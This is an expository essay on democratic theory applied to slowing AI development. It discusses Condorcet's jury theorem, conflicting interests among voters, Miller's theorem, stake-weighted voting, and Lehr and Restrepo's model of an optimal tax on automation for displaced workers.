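# Shared and Conflicting Interests in Decisions to Slow AI

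## Condorcet's theorem and its assumption of a shared interest

Slowing AI means deliberately making frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, arrive or spread later than it otherwise would. Both a three-month pause in training new models and a twenty-year moratorium count. In a democracy, voters may make this decision in a referendum or through the people they elect, usually by majority. Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, gives one reason to trust majorities. It shows that if voters judge independently and each is a little more likely to be right than wrong, a large majority is very likely to be right.

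Condorcet's jury theorem rests on a shared-interest assumption, that the same option is correct for every voter. This is fairly clear in a jury trial, where the defendant either did it or didn't. But slowing AI may let a translator keep her job for five more years and make a patient wait five more years for a drug. If the measure helps one of them and harms the other, the assumption fails, and the theorem can't be used to determine whether a vote on the measure is correct.

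### The theorem

Condorcet's setting has two options, one correct and one incorrect, and an odd number *n* of voters, so that nobody has to break a tie. Each voter picks the correct option with probability *p*, the voter's competence. The probability that a majority picks it is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum collects all the cases in which those *k* are a majority. With three voters of competence 0.6 there are only two terms: 0.216 for all three being right and 0.432 for exactly two, which makes 0.648. With 101 voters of competence 0.55, barely better than coins, the group is right with probability of about 0.84. With 1,001 such voters the figure passes 0.999.

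The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists two premises behind this. Every voter must have the same competence, which must exceed one half, and one voter's being right must not make another's being right more or less likely. Voters then behave like repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, and the majority becomes more likely to be right as voters are added. If competence is 0.45 instead of 0.55, the majority of the 101 voters is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

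The theorem's independence assumption is hard to satisfy, because even people who never speak to each other read the same news and make the same mistakes when it misleads them. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a revised version in which voters need only be competent more often than not across the range of problems they might face. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones in this version, but even a very large electorate can be wrong, because its accuracy is limited by the evidence its members share.

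The repaired theorem improves on the original but still assumes a shared interest. Both versions assume that exactly one option is correct in what Dietrich and Spiekermann call an "objective, voter-independent sense".

### Where the shared interest enters

A voter's competence is the probability of picking the correct option, so it can't be calculated until the correct option is defined. Suppose that slowing AI would benefit 60 of 101 voters and harm the other 41, and that each voter knows which option is better for them and votes for it. If the correct option is whichever is better for the individual voter, everyone has a competence of 1. If it is whichever is better for the whole group, competence is about 0.59 if that option is slowing AI and about 0.41 if it is carrying on. The same votes give three different values of competence, *p*, so when interests conflict there is no single value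 to use in the formula.

The theorem needs less agreement than one might think, because "shared interest" can mean several things. The table gives invented stakes for three voters. A voter's stake is how much better or worse off they would be if AI slowed than if it didn't.

| Reading of the assumption | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical payoffs | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Different payoffs, same best option | +9 | +2 | +1 |
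| Different interests, one common standard | +9 | −2 | −3 |

Identical payoffs are the simplest case and the rarest. Game theorists who study juries often assume something similar, that all jurors want the correct verdict equally and want nothing else. For AI, the closest case would be a disaster that killed everyone, though even then a child would lose more years than an eighty-year-old.

The theorem doesn't require voters to have equal payoffs. When payoffs differ but the best option is the same, Ana has nine times as much at stake as Carla. That may affect how hard each of them studies the question, but it doesn't change which option is best. A voter who asks "what is best for me?" and a voter who asks "what is best for all of us?" are looking for the same option, so competence means the same thing for both.

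In the bottom row, however, no option is best for all three. One may still be correct by some common standard, such as the total. Slowing AI is correct by that standard, since +9 − 2 − 3 = +4. But if Ana, Ben and Carla each judge their own interest without error and vote for it, slowing loses by two votes to one. For the theorem to apply, Ben has to accept the common standard and try to apply it, even though that means voting for a measure that makes him worse off.

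Jurors routinely decide cases without consulting their own interests. The verdict hardly affects them, though it matters enormously to the defendant, and the law supplies a standard that doesn't depend on what they would like. So conflicting interests don't by themselves keep the jury theorem from applying. The theorem fails to apply when voters have no common standard, or when they don't use the one they have.

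### Rousseau and the question voters answer

The idea that a vote might discover a common good is older than the theorem. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the good that citizens have in common, from the will of all, which results when everyone pursues a private interest. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, interpreted this distinction in light of Condorcet's theorem. They found three claims in Rousseau: a common good exists, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and when citizens try to identify it and vote accordingly, the assembly's vote is the most reliable way to find it. These claims are close to the jury theorem, with competence understood as accuracy about the common good and citizens in the minority understood to be mistaken about it.

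The article drew two comments and a reply, published together. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, accept that Condorcet throws light on Rousseau and agree on much else, but they differ over where a popular vote is most likely to go wrong. (They also disagree about who influenced whom. Grofman and Feld had suggested that Rousseau might have known of Condorcet's ideas through a mutual friend, the mathematician d'Alembert. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out that Rousseau had the doctrine in print by 1755, ten years before Condorcet and d'Alembert became associates, so the influence more likely ran the other way.)

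The disagreement that matters for slowing AI is about factions. Rousseau disliked them, and Grofman and Feld had explained that this was because voting in blocs leaves fewer independent judgements to pool. In their 1989 reply, they give the example of nine voters who each have a 0.6 chance of being right. A simple majority of these voters is right with probability 0.7334. If five of them settle the matter among themselves and then vote as a bloc, that probability drops to 0.6826.

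Estlund thought that this missed the worse problem, which is that members of a faction ask what is good for the faction while everybody else asks what is good for the society. He argued that a vote for option S is not itself a judgement, because the same ballot can express either "S is in the common interest" or "S is in the interest of my faction". Rousseau had made the same point about people who sell their votes, saying that they answer a question nobody put to them. When voters answer different questions, combining their votes does not make the result more reliable, however many voters there are and however well each one answers. Estlund also observed that if the common interest means what is in the interest of every citizen, some sets of individual interests will not contain one. The bottom row of the table is such a set.

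The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron did not separate the two questions so sharply. In his reading, the general will aims at a good that serves each person's individual interest. Competent voters follow the parts of their own interest that match everyone else's, while incompetent voters follow the parts that conflict. Self-interest is then one of the main causes of wrong answers to the right question, and need not be treated as a separate question.

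Waldron's view has some force in the case of AI. A shareholder who would lose money from a pause also has an interest in not living through a catastrophe, and may well overlook it when thinking about the share price. Reminding him of it could make him a better judge of the common good without asking him to sacrifice anything. But this works only if a common good of that kind exists. If Ben has already counted all his interests, including his safety, and still comes out at −2, then self-interest gives him no reason to vote for slowing AI. Waldron's reading therefore fits voters who share a best option but haven't noticed it, while Estlund's fits voters who don't share one.

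Waldron was not optimistic about large electorates. The bigger and more complicated the society, the more easily prejudice pushes voters' competence below one half, and the theorem then becomes an argument against majorities. Condorcet shared this worry, and one of his remedies was to limit popular votes to security, liberty and property, matters on which "a direct personal interest can adequately enlighten all minds". Slowing AI is plainly a matter of security, but the personal interests of the translator and the shareholder will lead them to opposite views on it.

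Grofman and Feld are among the theorem's strongest supporters, but they conceded a good deal in their reply and did not claim that the theorem applies to every decision. They agreed that a majority can go wrong by addressing the wrong question or by lacking the competence to answer the right one. They also rejected the idea that every choice has a public interest in it. They cited the political theorist Brian Barry's observation that Rousseau's general will cannot operate when a matter affects only some people, and that Rousseau also required a small state and rough economic equality for it to apply at all. But they maintained that the public interest can be more than the overlap among the interests of people now alive, and that citizens can judge systems of rules on their merits instead of asking what each rule will do for them. They still saw much of ordinary politics as reconciling conflicting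 preferences.

*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* raises a more radical doubt. It interprets Rousseau as saying that the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and is not just strong evidence of it. If he meant this, he disagrees with Condorcet, whose theorem assumes that the correct answer exists independently of the vote. Many people hold a similar view of democracy, that whatever the majority decides about AI is right because the majority decided it. This view may explain well why the losing side should obey, but it makes the jury theorem irrelevant, because the theorem estimates how likely the majority is to be right and on this view the majority is always right.

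Votes can be understood in two ways, which *Unveiling the Vote* calls the preference ideal and the judgement ideal. Under the first, people vote for what they want, and under the second, they vote for what they think is right. Real voters may well do some of both. Estlund's earlier thesis, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, rejects six ways of understanding votes as preferences and turns to interpreting them as statements about the common interest. The thesis is about how democratic theory should interpret votes, and it leaves open how people ought to vote. The jury theorem in its original form needs the judgement ideal, unless the same option happens to be best for everyone, in which case either ideal will do.

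### Black's objection

Duncan Black, the Scottish economist who rediscovered Condorcet's work on voting in the 1950s, thought the theorem had no place in politics. Jurors disagree about a fact, but Black held that voters have conflicting preferences and interests, which an election reconciles or adds up. On this view, neither a vote nor its outcome can be "correct" or "incorrect". The political scientist Miller (1994) answers by letting what counts as "correct" differ from one voter to the next.

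Setting that move aside, Black might mean that there are no facts about what a society ought to do. Many people believe this, and a defence of majority voting should not depend on their being wrong. But the theorem does not require such facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any standard will do if it does not depend on the vote itself, including one that a society has constructed beforehand. If a country has already agreed to judge technology policy by, say, its effect on life expectancy, then one option is better by that standard, and voters can be right or wrong about which.

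The conflict of interests is harder to get around. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest that much depends on the wording of the question. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union asks for a preference, whereas asking whether membership is "better for the UK" asks for a judgement that could be false. The 2016 referendum asked what the country "should" do, which could be either. A well-drafted question does seem to make a correct answer possible, but it cannot make people answer that question. A voter who expects to lose his livelihood may be asked what is better for the UK and answer according to his own finances. Black was wrong to rule out correct political decisions altogether, but he was right that holding a vote does not guarantee one.

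### Slowing AI as a choice between two options

To apply the theorem to slowing AI, one must first reduce the question to two suitable options. "Slow AI or don't" is too vague to be correct or incorrect, since a voter might favour a short pause and oppose a long one. An option can also be too specific. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss an objection that Estlund raised in later work: when one option is far more specific than the other, voters may be bad at recognising it even when it is correct. If the best policy were a pause of exactly eleven months and the alternative were "anything else", most people would pick "anything else" and be wrong. A fairer pair sets one definite measure against one definite alternative, such as a twelve-month pause in training larger models against continuing under the present rules.

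Even this tidy question has two parts. The factual part is what the delay would do, including whether a year's pause would lower the chance of a serious accident or whether developers in other countries would use the year to catch up, how many jobs would last longer, and how many treatments would arrive later. These questions may be very hard, but each has the same answer for everyone. If the translator thinks that a pause would reduce accidents and the shareholder thinks it wouldn't, at least one of them is mistaken, whatever either stands to gain. The jury theorem can apply to this part even if people have no shared interest in the outcome, as long as they report what they believe and the evidence they share does not mislead them. The second condition is a serious concern because AI has a short record.

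The evaluative part is who the results are better for and whose benefit should decide. The translator and the shareholder could agree on every forecast about jobs and treatments and may still vote on opposite sides, without either having made an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between a parliament's decision on health spending, which depends partly on values, and a climate panel's forecast of temperature, which does not. More research on AI would help with the factual part, but it would not turn the shareholder's loss into a gain.

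A referendum records a voter's judgment of the pause and their personal stake in it as a single vote, so the result doesn't show which of the two motivated the vote. A vote against the pause can mean "it won't work" or "it will work, but I'll be worse off". Suppose the pause passes by 60 votes to 41. If all 101 voters were judging the common good, the theorem treats the 41 as mistaken, and the size of the majority is some evidence that the pause is a good idea. If all 101 were voting their own interests with full knowledge, the 41 made no mistake, and the count shows only that the pause helps more people than it harms.

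## What a majority vote finds when interests conflict

Few voters fully understand their own interests. A nurse may want safe treatments and steady work without knowing whether a year's pause in AI development would bring her either. Miller found that when people try to vote for their own interests but often get them wrong, the majority still tends to get what is best for it, unless the minority understands its interests a good deal better than the majority does.

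### Miller's theorem

Miller defines the correct option for each voter as the one she would choose with full information. A voter's competence is the probability that she votes for that option.

Suppose voters choose between slowing AI and carrying on, and that slowing is correct for a share M of them, more than half, while carrying on is correct for the remaining 1 − M. Slowing is then the majority interest. Miller counts the result as correct if slowing wins, because fully informed voters would have chosen it. Such a vote aggregates information, since people who each know a little reach the same result as they would if they knew everything.

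Votes for slowing come from both groups. Members of the majority vote for it when they judge their interest correctly, which happens with probability p₁. Members of the minority vote for it when they make a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − p₂. The expected share of the vote for slowing is therefore

S = M p₁ + (1 − M)(1 − p₂).

Slowing can expect to win if S is greater than ½. Since ½ is the same as M/2 + (1 − M)/2, subtracting it from both sides leaves

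M(p₁ − ½) > (1 − M)(p₂ − ½).

Each side of this inequality is a group's size multiplied by how far its members' accuracy exceeds 50%. If voters make mistakes independently, the result in a large electorate will be very close to the expected one, so the group with the larger product will almost certainly win.

The table works through two cases. In both, 60% of voters would gain from slowing AI.

| | Equal competence | Better-informed minority |
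|---|---|---|
| Competence of the 60% who gain from slowing | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Competence of the 40% who lose from it | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Correct votes for slowing | 36% | 33% |
| Mistaken votes for slowing | 16% | 12% |
| Total for slowing | 52% | 45% |

When competence is equal, both groups make mistakes at the same rate, but the larger group makes more of them. Slowing loses 24% of the electorate to mistakes by people it would help and gains 16% from mistakes by people it would harm. It still wins with a probability of about 0.90 among 1,001 voters and above 0.9999 among 10,001. In the second case slowing loses, and a larger electorate makes its defeat more certain. Among 1,001 voters, slowing has less than one chance in a thousand of winning, even though it is better for 60% of them.

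Miller uses the term "attenuation" for the shrinking of the majority's lead. If both groups have the same competence p, the lead over one half shrinks to 2(p − ½) times its true size. At p = 0.6 that factor is 0.2, so a true lead of ten points becomes two. A close result is therefore poor evidence that interests are closely divided. A 52% vote for slowing could come from an electorate in which 52% gain from it and nobody votes against their own interest, or from one in which 60% gain and 40% of each group vote against their own interest by mistake.

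Low competence alone does little harm to the majority. If competence is 0.51 on both sides, slowing still gets 50.2% of the vote, which is almost certain to be enough among a million voters. The harm comes from a gap in competence between the groups, which can appear for ordinary reasons. Miller starts from the economist Anthony Downs's argument that most people sensibly remain ignorant about a policy, because learning about it takes time and a single vote hardly ever decides an election. But people with strong feelings about an issue tend to follow it anyway, and Miller points out that such a minority can beat a more apathetic majority just by making fewer mistakes. Either side of the AI question could have this advantage. An investor in AI companies reads about regulation because it affects his portfolio, and a translator reads about it because she is wondering whether to retrain.

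### Sixteen simulated referendums

To see how often this happens, Miller used the American National Election Studies, academic surveys of US voters, with 1,989 respondents from 1984 and 1,775 from 1988. Respondents placed themselves and the two presidential candidates (or, for one item in each year, the two parties) on a scale for issues such as defence spending, health insurance and aid to minorities. Miller used respondents' own positions to construct a referendum on each issue, leaving out people who were in the middle of the scale or had no opinion. He then constructed an election in which the same people voted for whichever candidate they believed was closer to them on that issue alone. Someone who wanted more defence spending in 1984, but wrongly thought that Walter Mondale wanted it too, would vote for Mondale and so against her own position. The referendum result represented what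 people truly wanted, and any difference in the election result came from what they didn't know about the candidates.

In 1984, 605 respondents favoured an increase in defence spending and 569 favoured a decrease, so the increase would have won a referendum with 51.5%. In the simulated election, it won with 50.8% if people who couldn't tell the candidates apart abstained. Across all sixteen issues, the election and referendum results differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

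The election reversed the referendum four times. All four were among the seven issues on which the majority position had less than 55% support, and Miller attributes them to a minority that knew the candidates' positions better. On aid to minorities in 1984, the majority position fell from 54.3% to 47.7% and lost. In 1988, the majority position on the same issue fell from 64.8% to 51.5% and narrowly won. The better-informed side on this issue was on balance poorer, so richer people are not always the better informed.

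In 127 multiple-choice tests that Miller had given to undergraduates, the average student scored about 62%, while an answer sheet made up of the most popular answer to each question would have scored about 87%. In the simulated elections, individual voters were right about 60% of the time and the majority was right on 75% of the issues. Pooling helped in both settings, but less when people wanted different things. Miller's explanation is that when interests conflict, the true majority may be barely above one half, in which case even a small error can reverse the result.

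The study tests only part of what matters for AI. Miller took people's stated positions as their true preferences, though he acknowledged that better-informed respondents would have held some different ones. His figures therefore measure mistakes about which candidate favours a policy. A referendum on slowing AI would have no candidates, so the mistakes would be about whether the policy serves the voter. The surveys did not measure those mistakes, which could easily be more common, because nobody can look up what a pause would do to their wages in ten years the way most people can look up a candidate's position on defence.

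There is also no simple way to check a real vote afterwards. *Does This Democracy Work?* describes the problem as circular, because people need to know the right decision to test an election's reliability, but need a reliable election to know it. When voters' interests conflict, anyone checking the vote would need to know the right decision for each voter separately.

### Correct for whom?

*Epistemic Network Injustice* (Spiekermann 2020) credits the idea of a separate standard for each voter first to work that Miller published in 1986. The philosopher Alvin Goldman arrived at it independently in 1999. He argued that for democracy to work, voters need to know which candidate or policy would bring about results that are better from their own point of view, and that the more of them know this, the better the prospects of a democratically good outcome. If most voters know it, most get what they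 would want. In 2016, Christian List and Spiekermann formalized the idea as a jury theorem in which there is a separate truth for each voter instead of a single truth for all.

In this version, calling slowing AI correct "overall" means only that it is correct for more voters than carrying on is. This is a much weaker claim than the one Condorcet's theorem supports. It doesn't imply that slowing is good for the country, and a voter on the losing side may learn only that more people are on the other side.

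The overall answer also depends on who can vote. Suppose slowing is correct for 60 of 100 voters in one region, and 50 people in a neighbouring region then get the vote, 40 of whom would lose from slowing. Slowing is now correct for 70 people and carrying on for 80, so the overall answer has switched even though nothing about AI or anyone's interests has changed. New voters can only add evidence about whether a pause would reduce accidents, but they can change what the majority's interest is. Anyone who defends a vote on AI by saying that it found the majority interest therefore also has to defend the choice of electorate.

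### Finding the group's interest first

A majority that keeps losing because its members misjudge their own interest could hold an internal ballot before the election on which option is better for people like them, and then all vote for the option that won. Goodin and Spiekermann (2014), in *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, call this epistemic solidarity. A single option is correct for everyone in the group, so the original jury theorem applies to its internal ballot.

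Goodin and Spiekermann imagine a society in which two groups have opposite interests. The one million "Masses" each have a 0.51 chance of recognising their interest, and the 200,000 "Elites" each have a 0.70 chance. The table gives the votes each side can expect, depending on who holds a ballot first.

| Who votes among themselves first | Votes for the Masses' interest | Votes for the Elites' interest |
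|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 570,000 | 630,000 |
| Only the Elites | 510,000 | 690,000 |
| Only the Masses | 1,060,000 | 140,000 |
| Both groups | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

Without a preliminary ballot, the Masses lose to the Elites, a group one-fifth their size, because 490,000 of the Masses mistakenly vote against their own interests. If the Masses hold a preliminary ballot, they win easily, whatever the Elites do. Small groups also benefit from a preliminary ballot, though less reliably. For 100 Masses with competence 0.55 against 21 Elites with competence 0.70, the chance of a result in the Masses' interest is 56% if neither group holds one, 84% if the Masses do, and 16% if only the Elites do.

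In Grofman and Feld's example, a bloc of five made an assembly of nine voters less accurate because all nine were looking for the same answer and the bloc discarded some of their judgements. But when interests conflict, the votes of people outside the group are no evidence of what is good for its members, so the members lose nothing by ignoring them.

The same method would let the 60% majority win in the second case above, where slowing AI got 45% of the vote. If all of them first voted among themselves and followed the result, slowing would get about 72%. By Goodin and Spiekermann's formula for incomplete participation, slowing would get more than half the vote once about 19% of the majority did this. Trade unions and patients' associations already do something similar when they poll their members and then recommend a vote, although members remain free to ignore the recommendation.

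The method has two weak points, and AI presses on both. The first comes from the jury theorem itself: if everyone in a profession has read the same misleading article about automation, the ballot will return the article's conclusion. (Goodin and Spiekermann also assume that members vote sincerely in the preliminary ballot, which strategic voters might not do.)

The harder problem is knowing whom to vote with, because people who are unsure what is good for them may also be unsure whose interests match theirs. Spiekermann points out that agreement about a policy is weak evidence of a shared interest. Two people may support the same option because their interests match, or because one of them has misjudged. His example is the Greek bailout referendum of 2015. Either austerity or default might have been disastrous for most Greeks and fine for a few, and it was very hard to tell which. A software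 engineer who owns some shares in the AI company she works for has a similar difficulty. She has something in common with the investors, but she may also be among the first to lose her job.

Mistakes of this kind can help the smaller group. In one of Goodin and Spiekermann's simulations, only the Elites hold a ballot, and they do best when about 15% of people pick the wrong group. Because the Masses are more numerous, more of them stray into the Elites' ballot than Elites stray out of it. The Masses who stray in are outnumbered there, and they then vote against their own interest in the election.

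In Spiekermann's later model, people find their allies by trial and error over many rounds of voting. After each round they learn which option was better for them, and they can drop contacts whose opinions were wrong for them. A country is unlikely to vote on AI many times. It might vote once on a twelve-month pause, and afterwards no one could observe how they would have fared under the other option. Groups that already exist for other reasons, such as unions and investors' associations, would probably do most of the organising, whether or not they bring together people with the same interests in AI.

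### The objection from stakes

Suppose the majority makes no mistakes. Sixty people would each gain 1 unit of well-being from slowing AI, because their working lives would be a little less disrupted. Forty would each lose 5, because they are waiting for a treatment that slowing AI would delay. Slowing passes by 60 votes to 40. The vote correctly identifies the majority's interest, but the outcome seems bad overall, because gains of 60 and losses of 200 leave a net loss of 140.

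The example also works in reverse, with sixty people who would miss out on a slightly better phone and forty who would keep their livelihoods. In both versions, the ballots show which option is in each person's interest but not how much that person has at stake. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) studies distortion, which measures how much welfare a voting rule can lose because it lacks this information. Without some further assumption, distortion has no upper limit, because the ballots would be the same if each of the forty stood to lose 5,000 instead of 5.

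One remedy is to give more votes to people with more at stake. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They regard equal votes as the special case in which stakes are roughly equal, which they think is plausible for general elections. They argue that unequal power is already common and uncontroversial elsewhere. For example, a town decides its local affairs without a national vote, and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares.

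Weighting by stakes also has a precise justification, which takes only a few lines. Let gᵢ be voter i's gain from slowing, negative if she would lose. Give her a number of votes equal to the size of gᵢ, ignoring its sign, and suppose that everybody votes for their own interest. Slowing then receives the sum of all the gains, and carrying on receives the sum of all the losses. So slowing wins exactly when

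(sum of gains) > (sum of losses), which is to say when Σ gᵢ > 0.

The weighted vote therefore always selects the option with the larger total. In the example, the sixty have one vote each and the forty have five each, so slowing loses by 200 to 60. Among Ana, Ben and Carla, whose stakes were +9, −2 and −3, slowing lost by two votes to one under equal voting but wins by nine to five under weighted voting.

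Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version, in which they rescale each person's well-being so that an improvement from a low level counts for more than the same improvement from a high one. They then take the differences as before, and the vote selects the option with the larger rescaled total. The proof doesn't depend on whether any such total is the right moral standard.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that there is still reason to hold a vote after the stakes have been measured, because the weights require only the size of each person's stake. Officials may know that a measure will greatly affect fishermen without knowing whether the fishermen are for or against it, and they learn this from the vote.

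The proof assumes that nobody misjudges their own interest. If people make mistakes, Miller's inequality applies again, with total stakes in place of head counts. Let G be the sum of the gains and L the sum of the losses. Slowing is then expected to win if G(p₁ − ½) is greater than L(p₂ − ½). With gains of 100, losses of 60 and the competences of 0.55 and 0.70 used earlier, the two sides come to 5 and 12. Slowing loses although it would do more good than harm, because weighting votes corrects for unequal stakes but not for unequal information.

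However, unequal information can itself give some voters more weight. In the case where slowing got 45%, members of the minority voted for their own interest with a probability 0.20 above chance, and members of the majority 0.05 above, so on average a minority voter had four times as much effect on the result. If the minority also had about four times as much at stake per person, the defeat of the majority interest was not a bad outcome. Abstention can have the same effect, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe. Forty people with a lot at stake will outvote sixty with little if more than a third of the sixty stay at home. But this correction is very rough. People follow politics for many reasons besides having a lot to lose, such as education and free time, so the extra influence may go to people with less at stake.

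John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people additional votes, and a similar scheme for AI might give them to people who understand the technology. This would be a mistake when interests conflict. If the better-informed 40% had two votes each, the vote for slowing would fall from 45% to about 41%, and the majority would be even further from getting what is good for it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for expertise because knowing more doesn't give a person the right to represent other people's interests. They would rather have experts influence the result by persuading voters.

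Many people will dislike unequal votes however they are allocated. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* discusses the worry that such votes create a hierarchy in which citizens no longer relate to each other as equals. It quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny: "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." The article argues that weights based on different stakes need not have this effect. That seems right for some cases, since few people feel demeaned when the residents of a street have the main say over its parking. It is harder to believe of a national referendum in which one citizen gets one ballot paper and her neighbour gets five. People who accept unequal weights also disagree about how to set them. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby think that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method is open to serious objections, and they propose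 a criterion based on personal autonomy instead.

### Measuring stakes in AI

Even a convinced supporter of weighted voting would struggle to apply it to AI. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't claim to have a ready-made method, and they insist that stakes must be measured separately for each pair of options. We can infer little about a voter's stake in a twenty-year moratorium from her stake in a three-month pause. They also define stakes by how well people's lives go, not by money or strength of feeling. So someone would have to decide how many months of lost wages equal a month's delay in a cancer treatment, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think only a theory of justice can settle such comparisons.

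Stakes in a delay are also easy to overstate, because a pause often changes only when something happens. If a twelve-month pause lets a translator keep her job for another year, her stake is roughly that year's pay, less whatever she would have earned in other work, rather than the value of her whole career. An AI company may announce that a pause would cost it billions, when much of the revenue would arrive later or go to another firm. But a patient who dies during the year of delay loses everything the treatment would have given her. People on every side of the debate tend to cite the full value or the full harm of AI, when they should cite the part that depends on the delay.

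Weighted voting would give people another reason to exaggerate their losses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, nobody gains by voting insincerely. The incentive to exaggerate comes earlier, when officials set the weights. A group that persuades officials to double its estimated losses doubles its votes. Officials could ignore such claims and use something easier to observe, such as occupation, but people in the same occupation can have opposite interests. A translator who owns an agency may profit from the same software that puts her freelance colleagues out of work.

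The most serious difficulty is that people's stakes in AI depend on forecasts, and they disagree enormously about those forecasts. Suppose a shareholder would lose 5 units from a pause and 1,000 from dying in an AI catastrophe. If the pause lowers his probability of dying that way by 0.1 percentage points, the added safety is worth 1 unit to him and he loses 4 overall. If it lowers the probability by a full point, the added safety is worth 10 and he gains 5. The forecast determines both how much he has at stake and which side he is on. Officials could know how much a measure mattered to the fishermen without knowing which side they were on, but they can't do that for the shareholder. To work out how many votes he should have, they would first have to settle how dangerous AI is, which is one of the main things the voters disagree about.

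## Workers and the pace of automation

Even if everyone agreed on how dangerous AI is, people would still have to work out how its pace affects their jobs. A pause that lets a translator keep her job for another year may benefit her a lot or not at all, depending largely on what she does with the year.

### Postponing a loss and shrinking it

Suppose four translators each earn $50,000 a year, but can earn only $35,000 once AI can do their work. Each then loses $15,000 a year until they retire or move into another job at their old pay. Changing jobs takes four years of evening classes, and not everyone can do it. The table shows each translator's total loss, ignoring interest.

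| Translator | Loss if AI arrives today | Loss if AI arrives in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dina, who starts retraining when AI arrives | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Emil, who starts retraining today | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Freya, who can't retrain and retires in 3 years | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| Goran, who can't retrain and retires in 20 years | $300,000 | $285,000 |

The delay only postpones Dina's loss, but it reduces the losses of the other three by $15,000 each. Emil gets a head start on retraining, while Freya and Goran have one fewer year of losses before they retire. The $15,000 is a third of Freya's loss but only a twentieth of Goran's.

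A student who hasn't chosen a career can avoid the loss by choosing one other than translation, provided she knows that AI is coming. A delay could hurt her if translation agencies keep hiring for a few more years and, thinking the work is safe, she spends those years training for it. But a delay gives a newly qualified translator time to find a first job and gain experience, which may be harder for AI to replace than textbook knowledge.

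Many other people only lose from a delay. An editor who could check twice as many translations with AI's help waits longer for whatever raise that would bring. Investors wait longer for returns, and people who buy translations keep paying the old price. A plumber mostly gains from AI as a consumer, though he may lose if displaced office workers take up plumbing. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile at about the point when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual ones.

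Most people belong to several of these groups. The translators are also consumers, and their pension funds may well hold shares in AI companies. So slower automation can reduce someone's loss at work but still leave them worse off overall.

### Lehr and Restrepo's model

Lehr and Restrepo (2024) ask in *Optimal Gradualism* whether a government should slow automation to help the workers it replaces. Their model divides the economy into islands, each standing for a kind of job, and all workers start with the same wage. Then a technology arrives that can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper each year. Wages on these disrupted islands fall, while real wages elsewhere rise because goods from the disrupted islands now cost less. Disrupted workers move to other islands only slowly, since each has the same small chance of leaving in any given year.

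The government can tax the use of the technology and share the revenue equally among everyone. On a disrupted island, people and machines do the same work, so a firm won't pay a person more than a machine would cost, tax included:

wage = (1 + τ) / A

Here τ is the tax rate and A is the machine's productivity, so 1/A is the cost of getting one worker's output from a machine. If A is 1.25, the machine costs 0.80 and the wage falls from 1 to 0.80. A 10% tax raises the wage to 0.88. The tax supports workers while they look for a way off the island, but it also leads firms to use less of the cheaper method, so the economy produces less than it could.

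The first small tax costs almost nothing. The purchases that a 1% tax deters are ones that would have saved firms less than 1%, so very little output disappears, while every worker on the island gets a higher wage. Each further increase deters more valuable purchases. The best tax is the one at which the harm from lost output has caught up with the benefit to disrupted workers. If workers leave at a fixed rate whatever the government does, it satisfies

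τ = Σ (Wₓ / M) × (χₓ / χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ ln wₓ / ∂ ln k), summed over every island x,

where Wₓ is the total wages paid on island x, M is spending on the technology and k is the amount in use. χₓ is the social value of an extra dollar for a worker on that island, and χ̄ is the average of this value across all workers. The last factor measures how far the island's wage falls, in per cent, when use of the technology rises by 1%. (On undisrupted islands the last two factors are both negative, so these islands push the tax up as well.)

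The tax should therefore be high when the technology lowers wages a lot and the people it hurts have had to cut their spending sharply. It should also be higher early on, when most of them are still stuck on the old islands. As they leave, fewer people benefit from supporting wages there, and the best tax falls towards zero.

### What the model gives for routine jobs

Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of routine work in the United States between 1985 and 2007, which affected clerks, sales staff, production workers and people who move goods. The economist Guido Matias Cortes had found that people in routine jobs in the mid-1980s later fell well behind similar workers. Using his data, Lehr and Restrepo estimated the gap in income growth at 16% by 2007. A loss that large and lasting implies that few workers moved to undisrupted jobs. The model reproduces it if about 2.7% of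 disrupted workers did so each year. At that rate, ignoring retirement, half would still be in disrupted jobs after about 26 years.

The table gives the resulting changes in welfare in terms of consumption, so −3% is as bad as permanently consuming 3% less. The ranges come from different assumptions about whether workers can borrow and whether they can insure each other against being among the last to move.

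| | Disrupted workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the workforce | about 28% | about 72% |
| Welfare change from automation, untaxed | −1% to −3% | +8% |
| Effect of adding the best tax | +2 to +4 points | −1 to −2 points |

The best tax on automation starts between 7% and 16%, depending on the same assumptions, and declines over the following decades. This tax turns automation from a loss into a small gain for disrupted workers. In the versions where workers can save, the best policy blocks the technology completely for the first four or five years. Lehr and Restrepo note that this amounts to announcing the technology in advance, so that people can save and start moving before it arrives. The same delay would help much less if nobody knew when it would end.

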